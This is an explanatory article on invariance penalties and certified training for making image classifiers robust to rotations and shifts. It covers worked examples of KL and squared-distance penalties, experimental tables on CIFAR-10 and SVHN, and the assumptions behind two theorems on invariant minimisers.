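# Invariance penalties and verified losses as defences against transformed inputs: what they guarantee

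## Transformed inputs and the kinds of robustness claim

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". It is robust to a transformation, such as a small rotation, if it still returns the right label after the picture is transformed that way. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and ordinary training does not reliably make them robust. Two families of training methods aim to fix this. Invariance regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective, and the penalty grows as the network's output on a transformed picture moves further from its output on the original. Certified training minimises a verified loss, which is a computed upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed transformation of the picture could produce. Both methods can also be applied to text, where the transformation may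 be a change of wording.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) gives an example of the failure that these methods target. A standard network labels a picture correctly at most of the angles tested, which ran up to 30 degrees either way, but labels it "airplane" at one angle. Even if the network had been trained with an invariance penalty and the penalty had ended up low, this failure would still be possible. The penalty is averaged over training pictures, so it can be low even if the network fails badly on one of them, and this picture may not have been among them. Training also tries only some of the possible angles. Finally, the penalty measures only how much the network's outputs differ from one another, not whether they are correct, so it stays low for a picture that the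 network mislabels in the same way at every angle.

Failures like this one are common. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 92.62% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Rotating each picture by a random angle of at most 30 degrees reduced accuracy to 75.36%. Accuracy was 24.71% when they tested each picture at 31 evenly spaced angles and required the network to label it correctly at every one. It fell to 2.80% when the search also included shifts of up to 3 pixels.

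Newer architectures still have this weakness. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, fail under the same kind of search as older convolutional networks. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that moving a picture by a single pixel can significantly change its internal representation for about 40% of test images in strong general-purpose models. The problem looks milder when measured by average accuracy. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports only minor drops under rotation for models of the CLIP family, which learn from images paired with captions. These results are compatible because a network can do well on a typical rotation even when most pictures have some angle at which it fails, as the 75% and 25% from Engstrom's single network illustrate.

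### From one picture to a transformation set

A parameterised transformation is a function $T(x,\theta)$ that takes a picture $x$ and one or more numbers $\theta$ and returns a new picture. For rotation, $\theta$ is the angle $\varphi$. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, set out the standard computation. Put the origin at the centre of the picture, with $u$ running to the right and $v$ upwards. For each pixel position $(u,v)$ of the new picture, the program works backwards to the point of the old picture that lands there:

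$$u' = u\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi, \qquad v' = v\cos\varphi - u\sin\varphi .$$

When $\varphi = 10°$, the pixel at $(10, 0)$ takes its content from the point $(9.85, -1.74)$, where the old picture has no pixel. Bilinear interpolation uses a weighted average of the four pixels around that point. Each pixel's weight is $(1 - d_x)(1 - d_y)$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are its horizontal and vertical distances from the point. Here the pixel at $(10,-2)$ gets weight 0.625, $(10,-1)$ gets 0.223, $(9,-2)$ gets 0.112 and $(9,-1)$ gets 0.040. In the explicit formula that *TSS* (2020) gives, points outside the old picture take the value zero, which is black.

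Because of interpolation, two rotations in a row do not give the same picture as one rotation by the summed angle, as *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out. Interpolation can also put kinks in a pixel's value as a function of the angle, where the source point crosses from one group of four pixels into the next. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) treats this lack of smoothness as part of the verification problem. Rotation also cuts off part of the picture and leaves black corners, which is a possible confounder. To check this, Engstrom's group surrounded each picture with a black border before rotating it, so that nothing was lost, and trained on bordered pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 network then got only 12.44% right over the 31 angles, so lost corners do not explain the failures.

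The transformation set of a picture collects everything that the allowed parameters can make of it:

$$G(x) = \{\, T(x,\theta) : \theta \in \Theta \,\},$$

where $\Theta$ is the allowed range, for example all angles from $-30°$ to $30°$. Since the angle varies continuously, no test can run through the set one member at a time. The set also depends on the picture one starts from. A photograph taken with a 20-degree tilt has a set that reaches 50 degrees from upright. For their theorems Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml therefore use a set that all naturally occurring versions of one picture share, and in their experiments they search a range around each picture that they intend to be wide enough to cover it.

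### The robust loss

A network $f$ with ten classes returns ten scores for a picture. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss $\ell$, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. A probability of 0.9 on the true label gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.00.

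The natural loss is the average of this quantity over untransformed inputs, $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)$, where $X$ is a random input, $Y$ its label and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the distribution from which both come. The robust loss replaces each input by the worst member of its transformation set:

$$w(x,y) = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} \ell\big(f(T(x,\theta)),\,y\big), \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\, w(X,Y).$$

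Here $w(x,y)$ is the worst loss on a single input $x$ with label $y$, and the robust loss is the average of $w$ over the distribution. The symbol $\sup$ means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest. Suppose a network gives the true label of a picture a probability of 0.9 at 30 of 31 angles and 0.05 at the other. The average loss on that picture over the 31 angles is about 0.20. The robust loss instead uses the picture's worst loss, which is at least about 3.00, and higher if some angle between the 31 is worse.

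A regulariser is a term that a training procedure adds to the loss in order to favour models with some property beyond a good fit to the labels. With an invariance penalty $R$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$, a fixed positive number, the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\ell(f(X),Y) + \lambda\, R(f,X)\,\big].$$

A common choice for $R$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities on the transformed and the original picture. For distributions $p$ and $q$, it equals $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. Other penalties use other distances or choose the transformed picture differently.

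### Invariant, correct and equivariant outputs

An output is invariant on a transformation set if $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ in $G(x)$, and correct if it matches the true label. Neither property implies the other. A constant classifier returns the same scores for every picture, so its output never changes under any transformation and any penalty on such changes is zero, but on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. For an invariant model, the largest loss over the transformation set equals the loss on the original picture, so the robust loss equals the natural loss. Both may still be high; for a constant classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, they are $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

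In practice, a model can behave almost like a constant classifier. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, by showing them pairs of handwritten characters and asking whether rotating the first could give the second. On English letters, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" to every pair, so its answer was perfectly stable at every angle from 10 to 90 degrees, but it scored 50.00%, the same as guessing. The larger commercial models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did better on the same letters, but still not well, at 67.84% and 68.27%.

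Some tasks need an equivariant function, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way, $f(T(x,\theta)) = T'(f(x),\theta)$, where $T'$ is the corresponding transformation of outputs. In image segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, rotating the picture by 90 degrees should rotate the map of labels by 90 degrees too. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests for this by transforming the picture, extracting the network's features, applying the inverse transformation to the features, and passing the result to a simple segmentation layer trained on unrotated pictures. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 1 as perfect. For DINOv2, a widely used vision model, it falls from 0.762 to 0.456 under a 90-degree rotation, but only to 0.760 under a shift.

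Invariance is desirable only when the transformation preserves the label. A "6" turned upside down is a "9", so a classifier that gives both the same answer must get at least one of them wrong. Most studies therefore consider only transformations that leave a person's judgement unchanged, such as rotations of at most 30 degrees. Within such a range, a robust classifier's answer must be both unchanged and correct.

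### Four claims about robustness

Robustness claims rest on different kinds of evidence and differ in what they cover. The table lists four kinds of claim. Here, a sample is a finite set of inputs drawn from a distribution, and the population is that whole distribution.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty value on training data | On average over the training inputs, the output changed by this much under the transformations that training tried | A recalculation on the same inputs and transformations that gives a different value |
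| Grid accuracy on test data | The model classifies this share of the test inputs correctly at every point of a stated finite grid | An input counted as correct that the model gets wrong at some grid point |
| Certificate for one input | The model's answer on this input is the same throughout its transformation set | One transformation in the set, on the grid or off it, that changes the answer |
| Statement about the population | On at most this share of all inputs from the distribution, the model fails somewhere in the transformation set | A fresh sample whose failure rate is too high to put down to chance |

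The rotated picture that a network misclassified as an airplane would refute a certificate for that picture. It would lower grid accuracy if the picture is in the test set and the angle that caused the error is on the grid. It would not change a reported penalty value or contradict a population statement that allows for some failures.

A certificate amounts to a statement about margins. For a picture to which the model gives the label $y$, it proves that

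$$f_y(x') - f_j(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in G(x) \text{ and every other label } j,$$

so that no transformation in the set lets another label overtake. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this, usually by bounding the scores over whole ranges of angles at once. A sound verifier never issues a certificate for an input on which the inequality fails somewhere. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) draws the same line for small changes to pixel values: a test measures accuracy against a fixed set of attacks and cannot guarantee the model's answer against others.

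The constant classifier has a valid certificate for every picture because its answer never changes. Certified accuracy therefore counts an input only if the model's answer is both certified and correct. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines it this way, which gives the constant classifier a certified accuracy of only 10%.

### Why true robust accuracy lies between two measurable numbers

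True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every member of the transformation set. Nobody can measure it directly by testing, but for a sound verifier and a grid that lies inside the transformation set,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{grid accuracy}.$$

The certified count is at most the true count, because an input that is certified and correctly classified is classified correctly everywhere in the set. The true count is at most the grid count, because the grid points are in the set. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) states the same ordering for attacks on pixel values.

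Suppose a model is tested on 100 pictures, with rotations of up to 30 degrees. It labels 92 of them correctly when they are upright, and 80 correctly at all 31 grid angles. Six of the 80 fail at some angle between two grid points, so the true figure is 74. The verifier certifies 60 of the 74 but cannot certify the other 14 because its bounds are too loose. Someone who runs both procedures learns only that the true figure is between 60 and 80. A finer grid that exposed four of the six failures would lower the upper figure to 76, and a tighter verifier that certified five more pictures would raise the lower one to 65.

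The same is true of measured values. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tested a CIFAR-10 network on a grid of 775 combinations of angle and shift and found 70.35% grid accuracy. On a grid of 7,500 combinations, the same kind of network scored 68.28%, so the coarser figure was slightly too high. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which a network fails on a picture and observed that they need not form one solid block, so a network that succeeds at neighbouring grid points may still fail between them.

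Even accuracy on unrotated pictures is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since it is the accuracy on a grid with a single point. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, Yang, Laurel and colleagues report a network with 80.5% ordinary accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy on those 10,000 test pictures lies between these two figures. Both figures must be for the same model, pictures and range of transformations. For example, the same network's certified accuracy was 65% on a subset of 100 test pictures that an earlier, slower verifier had used. The lower bound also depends on the verifier being sound. Verifiers that use random sampling have a small probability of issuing a false certificate, so their lower bounds hold only with high probability.

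## Invariance penalties: their forms, training procedure and measured effect

Networks trained with an invariance penalty come without certificates, so only tests can show what the penalty achieves. In 2019, Yang and colleagues wrote six penalties in one notation and tested them on rotations and shifts. They compared networks trained with these penalties to ordinarily trained networks and to architectures that other researchers had designed for rotated or shifted images. Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same idea to newer models but often measures robustness differently.

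### Six penalties

Let $f(x)$ be the network's scores for a picture $x$ with label $y$, and $p(x)$ the probabilities that softmax makes from them. Three of the penalties take the largest change anywhere in the transformation set $G(x)$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{loss}} &= \sup_{x' \in G(x)} \ell(f(x'),y) - \ell(f(x),y),\\
R_{\ell_2} &= \sup_{x' \in G(x)} \lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert_2^2,\\
R_{\text{KL}} &= \sup_{x' \in G(x)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big).
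\end{aligned}
$$

$R_{\text{loss}}$ is the worst-case loss increase. The loss on the original picture does not depend on $x'$, so the picture that maximises this penalty also maximises the loss. Adding $R_{\text{loss}}$ with penalty weight $\lambda$ to the loss on the original gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda \sup_{x' \in G(x)} \ell(f(x'),y).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ only the worst loss remains. Minimising it is adversarial training, which searches for a damaging version of each picture and trains the network on it. Adversarial training is therefore a special case of penalised training, and a second penalty can be added to it.

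The squared distance $R_{\ell_2}$ and the KL divergence $R_{\text{KL}}$ compare two outputs and do not use the label. Zhang and colleagues had already used the KL form, under the name TRADES, to defend against small changes to pixel values.

Two more penalties skip the search for their own maximum. They reuse the picture on which the loss is largest:

$$
x^\ast = \arg\max_{u \in G(x)} \ell(f(u),y), \qquad R_{\text{pair}} = \lVert f(x^\ast) - f(x)\rVert_2^2, \qquad R_{\text{KL-C}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x^\ast)\,\|\,p(x)\big).
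$$

$R_{\text{pair}}$ is adversarial logit pairing ("logits" is another name for the scores). Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in 2018 as a defence against pixel changes, but stronger searches for such changes later defeated it.

The sixth penalty involves no search. It averages a distance $h$, either the squared distance or the KL divergence, over random transformations of the picture:

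$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \in G(x)}\, h\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

In training, one or a few random draws stand in for the average.

### A worked example

Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and the true label is the first class. On a rotated version it gives $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$. The KL penalty for this pair is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx -0.224 + 0.458 + 0 \approx 0.23.$$

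The loss rises from $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ to $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, an increase of about 0.56. The predicted label also changes to the second class, which now has the highest probability.

The squared distance depends on the scores themselves, and many sets of scores lead to the same probabilities. If the scores equal the logarithms of the probabilities, the squared distance is about 1.15. Adding 1 to every score on the rotated picture leaves the probabilities and the KL penalty unchanged but raises the squared distance to about 4.87. $R_{\ell_2}$ and $R_{\text{pair}}$ therefore also penalise changes that don't affect the prediction.

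The penalty's value can also depend on whether the rotation is chosen to maximise the penalty or the loss. If a second rotation produces $(0.45, 0.05, 0.5)$, its loss is 0.80, lower than the 0.92 of the first rotation, but its KL divergence from the original output is 0.54. $R_{\text{KL}}$ uses the second rotation and equals 0.54. $R_{\text{KL-C}}$ uses the first, where the loss is larger, and equals 0.23.

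### One training step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program draws a batch of pictures (64 in Yang and colleagues' runs), flips each one left to right at random, and runs the inner search on every picture, in one of three ways.

The cheapest is a single random combination of angle and shift. Worst-of-$k$ draws $k$ random combinations, passes all $k$ versions through the network, and keeps the one with the highest loss or the highest penalty, depending on which penalty is in use. With $k = 10$ this means 640 passes for a batch of 64. Gradient search starts from a random combination $\theta$ and moves it repeatedly in the direction that raises the chosen function $g$:

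$$\theta \leftarrow \Pi_\Theta\big(\theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, g(T(x,\theta))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\Pi_\Theta$ moves any parameter that has left the allowed range back into it. The gradient is available because bilinear interpolation makes each pixel value a differentiable function of the angle and shift, except at the kinks. Yang and colleagues took five such steps per picture. Trying all 775 points of their test grid would be a stronger search, but it would take 49,600 passes per batch, which is too slow for training.

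The program then computes the loss against the true label on the original pictures, on the transformed pictures that the search found, or on both. It adds the penalty times $\lambda$, averages over the batch, and changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. With $\lambda = 1$ and the KL penalty, the example above contributes $0.36 + 0.23 = 0.59$ if the loss is computed on the original picture and $0.92 + 0.23 = 1.15$ if it is computed on the transformed one.

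Moving the output on the rotated picture towards $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, or the output on the original towards $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, would reduce the 0.23. The label loss opposes the second change, which would lower the probability of the true class. But if the network mislabels the original, the penalty may also move the output on the rotated picture towards the wrong class, and only the label loss counteracts this.

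### What the 2019 experiments found

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional network, for 80,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The transformations were rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, about a tenth of the picture's width. The 775-point test grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. Each figure in the table is the mean of five training runs. The researchers chose the penalty weight by grid accuracy on the test pictures, which may somewhat overstate the penalised networks' accuracy. "Upright" means accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

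| Training method | CIFAR-10 upright | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN upright | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Loss on originals, KL penalty on one random version | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
| Adversarial training, worst of 10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Same, plus logit pairing | 90.11% | 75.90% | 96.30% | 92.04% |
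| Same, plus squared distance | 90.53% | 77.06% | 96.53% | 92.55% |
| Same, plus KL penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

Adding the KL penalty to adversarial training cut the share of CIFAR-10 pictures with at least one failure on the grid from 28.83% to 22.53%, a relative reduction of 22%, compared with 24% on SVHN. The standard errors of the grid accuracies were about 0.3 percentage points or less, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the gains.

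The penalty helped even more in training without a search. Random rotations and shifts alone gave 58.29% on CIFAR-10. Adding a KL penalty on one random version of each picture raised this by 15 points, slightly above what adversarial training achieved without a penalty. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a developer with limited computing time, because the penalty needs only one transformed version per picture, while worst-of-10 needs ten passes to choose one.

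Searching harder for the worst transformation during training helped up to a point. With the KL penalty and the label loss on original pictures, CIFAR-10 grid accuracy was 73.50% for one random draw, 77.34% for the worst of 10 and 77.52% for the worst of 20. Gradient search gave 78.89% with the same penalty. It did not help adversarial training without a penalty, where grid accuracy was 69.74% with gradient search and 71.17% with the worst of 10. Gradient search was also a poor test of robustness. The adversarially trained network that scored 69.74% on the grid scored 89.87% when gradient search picked the test transformations, so reporting only the second figure would overstate robustness by 20 points.

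The finer distinctions between the penalties made little difference. With worst-of-10 search and the label loss on original pictures, the KL penalty gave 77.34% when the search maximised the penalty and 76.15% when it reused the picture with the largest loss. The squared distance gave about 75.4% either way. Putting the label loss on the original or the transformed pictures made no clear difference with the KL penalty (77.34% against 77.47%), but changed the result by about 1.5 points with the squared distance.

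Yang and colleagues found that the KL penalty generally did better than the squared distance. They suggested that this is because the KL divergence is stricter, since it is never smaller than the squared distance between two sets of probabilities. That inequality holds, but their squared distance compares scores, not probabilities, and can be far larger than the KL divergence, as in the worked example. It is therefore still unclear why the KL penalty did better.

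The penalties slightly lowered accuracy on upright CIFAR-10 pictures, from 91.76% to 90.41% when the KL penalty was added to adversarial training. On SVHN there was no such drop, and every penalised network in the table beat standard training on upright pictures as well. SVHN's house numbers already appear at varying tilts, and one of the paper's theorems gives conditions of this kind under which robustness and ordinary accuracy do not conflict. Larger penalty weights lowered upright accuracy, but grid accuracy stayed above that of the unpenalised methods over a wide range of weights.

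The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. Adversarial training reached 38.21% accuracy on the grid, and logit pairing raised this to 49.30%, or 52.58% with gradient search. The network still misclassified about half of the test pictures under at least one transformation.

### Penalties against architectures built for rotation

Another approach is to build invariance or equivariance into the network's architecture. Yang and colleagues tested three such designs. G-ResNet44 applies each filter in four orientations 90 degrees apart and in mirror image. Spatial Transformer Networks predict how a picture is tilted or displaced and warp it before classifying it. Equivariant Transformer Networks do something similar for a wider family of transformations.

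None of the three designs was robust with standard training. G-ResNet44 labelled 93.39% of upright CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 92.11% for the plain ResNet-32, but its grid accuracy was only 16.85%. An architecture that handles rotations of exactly 90 degrees need not handle a rotation of 17 degrees. Random rotations during training raised its grid accuracy to 71.64%. The plain ResNet-32 with random rotations and a KL penalty reached 73.50%, and 77.47% with worst-of-10 search. On SVHN, the best of the three designs reached 84.9%, compared with 90.69% for the plain network with a random-draw penalty.

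The specialised networks were trained with random rotations but without a penalty or adversarial search. The results therefore show that a penalty can make up for a plain architecture, but not how a specialised architecture would perform with a penalty. Yang and colleagues left testing that combination to future work.

The highest CIFAR-10 grid accuracy in the paper, 84.31%, comes from a two-stage system rather than any of these methods. One network estimates the transformation and a second classifies the corrected picture. The researchers reached this figure by subtracting the estimate from the true transformation and applying only the remainder to the original picture, but in practice neither the true transformation nor the original would be available. When the system had to rotate the transformed picture back instead, grid accuracy fell to 42.84%.

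More recent comparisons show better results for architecture, though on other transformations. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares VMamba, a network that reads a picture as a sequence of patches, with a version that has rotations built in. Both were trained on ImageNet-100, a hundred classes of larger photographs, with random rotations ranging from none to 180 degrees either way. Under the strongest augmentation, the ordinary network's accuracy varied between 85.00% and 86.50% over the four quarter-turns, and its accuracy on unrotated pictures fell from 87.96% to 86.50%. The equivariant version stayed between 88.44% and 88.58% under every training regime. But quarter-turns are the easiest case for built-in rotations, because they map a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself, and none of the four training regimes used a penalty. The 2019 finding about penalties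 and small angles therefore still stands.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests vision transformers on shifted pictures and scores each picture at its worst displacement. One test displaces crops by up to a set number of pixels in each direction, and the other uses displacements in steps of a sixth of a pixel. Its redesigned transformer outperforms the standard ones on both tests. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) modifies pretrained models, including ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, and fine-tunes them with rotations of up to 30 degrees. On ImageNet, it reports higher accuracy and smaller changes in the output under rotation, with no loss on ordinary pictures. Its main measure is accuracy under augmentation, which is not a worst case over a grid.

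*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) combines the two approaches in one penalty on the distance between the network's weights and the set of weights that make every layer equivariant. If this distance is zero, the network is equivariant by construction, even to transformations never sampled in training, whereas a penalty on outputs covers only the transformed pictures it was computed on. So far the evidence is one small numerical experiment, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work.

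### Newer models and newer measures

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) add to adversarial training a penalty that is the closest recent relative of those from 2019. It is the largest distance, not squared, between the scores on an original picture and on an altered one. To study attacks that the developer did not foresee, they trained a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against small pixel changes only, then tested it against StAdv, which warps a picture by moving its pixels slightly. The penalty raised accuracy on the warped pictures from 2.08% to 48.23%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 91.17% to 89.43% and lengthened training from 9 hours to 17.

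This gain depended heavily on the penalty weight. The 48.23% came with a weight of 1, and in separate runs with a weight of 0.5 the same accuracy rose only from 0.79% to 17.44%. Dai and colleagues also tried a penalty computed on random noise, which takes less computation. In initial training it raised accuracy on warped pictures but lowered accuracy under the pixel attack, and in later fine-tuning it often reduced robustness overall. They also report union accuracy, which counts a picture only if the network withstands every attack in a given list. Like grid accuracy, it can overstate true robustness but not understate it.

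*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) uses the KL penalty in the form that takes the least compute, on a randomly noisy or blurred copy of each picture, with a weight of 0.5. It puts the original output first in the KL divergence, which gives 0.21 instead of 0.23 in the worked example. It also adds a second term, $\max(0,\, 1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the gap between the true label's score and the highest other score. In the worked example this term is zero, because the gap on the original picture is $\ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 1.25$.

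For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, accuracy on clean pictures rose from 87.63% to 91.10%, and mean accuracy across types of artificial corruption rose from 39.92% to 43.48%. The network became more accurate in general, but the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy stayed at about 48 points. On CIFAR-100 the gap widened slightly. The standard corruption tests include noise and blur, which are also the kinds of change used in training. The published ablation removes both terms together, so it does not show how much the KL penalty contributed by itself.

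As the constant classifier showed, a penalty that compares only outputs stays at zero for a stable wrong answer. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness in models that answer questions about pictures. It starts from a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question, checks them against the known answer, and makes the better answers in the group more likely. In the paper's version, half of the answers come from the original picture and half from a rotated one. Each correct answer earns 1, and each answer in a pair earns an extra $\lambda$ only if both are correct and agree, so two identical wrong answers earn nothing. For questions whose answer would change with rotation, the method uses ordinary training.

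On a group of mathematical and logical benchmarks, the average accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 50.6% with the ordinary method and 52.8% with the paired reward. Accuracy went from 57.1% to 58.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, and only from 43.1% to 43.5% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These results suggest that training for agreement helps reasoning in general, but they were measured on the benchmarks' own pictures, so they don't show how often a rotation still changes a model's answer.

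In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues penalise changes in which parts of a picture the network relies on, rather than changes in its output. Their method fine-tunes a trained network in two stages. In the query stage, a program divides the picture into 16 regions and selects them one at a time, each time adding the region that most improves a score. The score is high if the selected regions alone lead the network to its original prediction and the remaining regions do not. The program stops when the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.7 from the selected regions alone. The ordered list of selected regions is the training target.

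In the training stage the program flips, rotates or otherwise transforms the picture and moves the listed regions with it. At step $i$ of the list, let $q_i(r)$ be the score after adding region $r$ to the regions already chosen, and let $r_i^\ast$ be the region that the list prescribes. Every other candidate $r$ then contributes

$$\max\big(0,\; q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^\ast) + \delta\big)$$

to the penalty, where $\delta$ is a small margin. With $\delta = 0.1$, a prescribed region that scores 0.50 and a rival that scores 0.45 give 0.05, while a rival at 0.30 gives nothing. A further term grows if the complete list fails to reach the 0.7 threshold on the transformed picture. The penalty applies only to pictures that the network labels correctly and confidently, and only if the selected regions are small. To save time, the program computes it once every 20 training steps.

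This penalty can reach zero while the network's output on the whole picture still changes, because it constrains only which regions matter and how far they support the prediction. The measurements bear this out to some extent. On a vision transformer, a score for how well the selected regions match before and after a flip almost doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27. The effect on accuracy, which Jiao and colleagues measured on two convolutional networks, was much smaller:

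| ImageNet accuracy | Unaltered | Crop | Rotation | Warp | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, before | 80.34% | 72.58% | 67.65% | 77.82% | 75.82% |
| ResNet-50, after | 80.22% | 72.61% | 68.34% | 78.45% | 76.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B, before | 83.75% | 78.07% | 75.38% | 80.04% | 78.89% |
| ConvNeXt-B, after | 83.45% | 77.94% | 75.22% | 80.83% | 79.71% |

The average gain over the four transformations is 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, though ConvNeXt-B got slightly worse under cropping and rotation. The paper does not report the variation across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell gains of this size from chance. Jiao and colleagues claim that the vision transformer ViT-B improves under every transformation, but the table they cite has no results on transformed images, and the manuscript still contains editing notes about missing support.

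The tests used a fixed list of transformations: ten crops, rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees in each direction, four warps and four reductions in size. The reported accuracy is an average over each kind of transformation and does not require a picture to be labelled correctly under every one. Worst-case accuracy can be much lower than such an average, as it was for the network that Engstrom and colleagues tested. ResNet-50's average accuracy under rotation rose by 0.69 points, but the share of pictures it labels correctly at all six angles could have risen or fallen.

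## What the theorems on invariance penalties assume and prove

In real training the penalty never reaches zero, but Yang and colleagues proved two theorems about what would follow if it did, for an idealised learner that knows the whole distribution of pictures and labels. The invariance theorem is that every function that minimises the robust loss is invariant, and that requiring a penalty of zero leads the learner to such a function. The no-trade-off theorem is that this robustness does not raise the natural loss, provided that the label does not vary within a transformation set.

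### Why the best robust function is invariant

In the theorems, the set that all naturally occurring versions of a picture $x$ share takes the place of the set $G(x)$ centred on $x$. Write $U(x)$ for this shared set. If $x'$ lies in $U(x)$, then $U(x') = U(x)$, so the sets never overlap, and together they contain every picture that can occur. The robust loss becomes

$$L_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x' \in U(X)} \ell(f(x'),Y).$$

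Let $\mathcal V$ be the class of all functions that are constant on every set, and $\mathcal F$ the class from which the learner may choose. If $\mathcal V \subseteq \mathcal F$, every minimiser of $L_{\text{rob}}$ lies in $\mathcal V$. If, in addition, the penalty $R$ is zero for exactly the functions in $\mathcal V$, then every solution of

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y) \quad \text{subject to } R(f,x,y) = 0 \text{ for every } (x,y) \text{ that can occur}$$

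also minimises $L_{\text{rob}}$.

The proof takes one set at a time. Suppose that $f$ gives several different answers on a set, and let $A$ be the collection of them. The robust loss charges each label the worst of these answers. Averaging over the labels that occur in the set gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{a\in A}\ell(a,Y)\Big]\;\ge\;\sup_{a\in A}\mathbb{E}\,\ell(a,Y)\;\ge\;\min_{a}\mathbb{E}\,\ell(a,Y).$$

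The last expression is the loss from giving the single best answer on the whole set, so replacing the varying answers with that one cannot raise the robust loss. Suppose half the pictures in a set are labelled 6 and half 9, and $f$ gives the label 6 a probability of 0.9 on some versions and 0.1 on others. For each label, there is a version on which its probability is only 0.1, so the robust loss is 2.30. A function that gives both labels 0.5 on every version has a robust loss of 0.69.

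The claim about the constrained problem holds because the robust and natural losses of an invariant function are equal. A learner confined to $\mathcal V$ who minimises one therefore also minimises the other, and no function outside $\mathcal V$ does better.

The theorem as printed assumes only that zero penalty implies invariance, but the proof also needs invariance to imply zero penalty. Otherwise, a penalty that is zero only for constant classifiers would satisfy the assumption, and the constrained learner would end up with a constant classifier. The squared distance meets both conditions, and so does the KL divergence if invariance means equal probabilities instead of equal scores. The worst-case loss increase fails the printed condition because it can be zero while the output changes. For example, the outputs $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$ have the same loss when the first class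 is correct.

### Why robustness need not raise the natural loss

The no-trade-off theorem also assumes $Y \perp X \mid U(X)$. This means that once we know which set a picture belongs to, knowing which member it is gives no further information about the label. The label may still be uncertain. If people call a blurred animal a dog 80% of the time and a wolf 20% of the time, the premise holds as long as these shares are the same at every angle.

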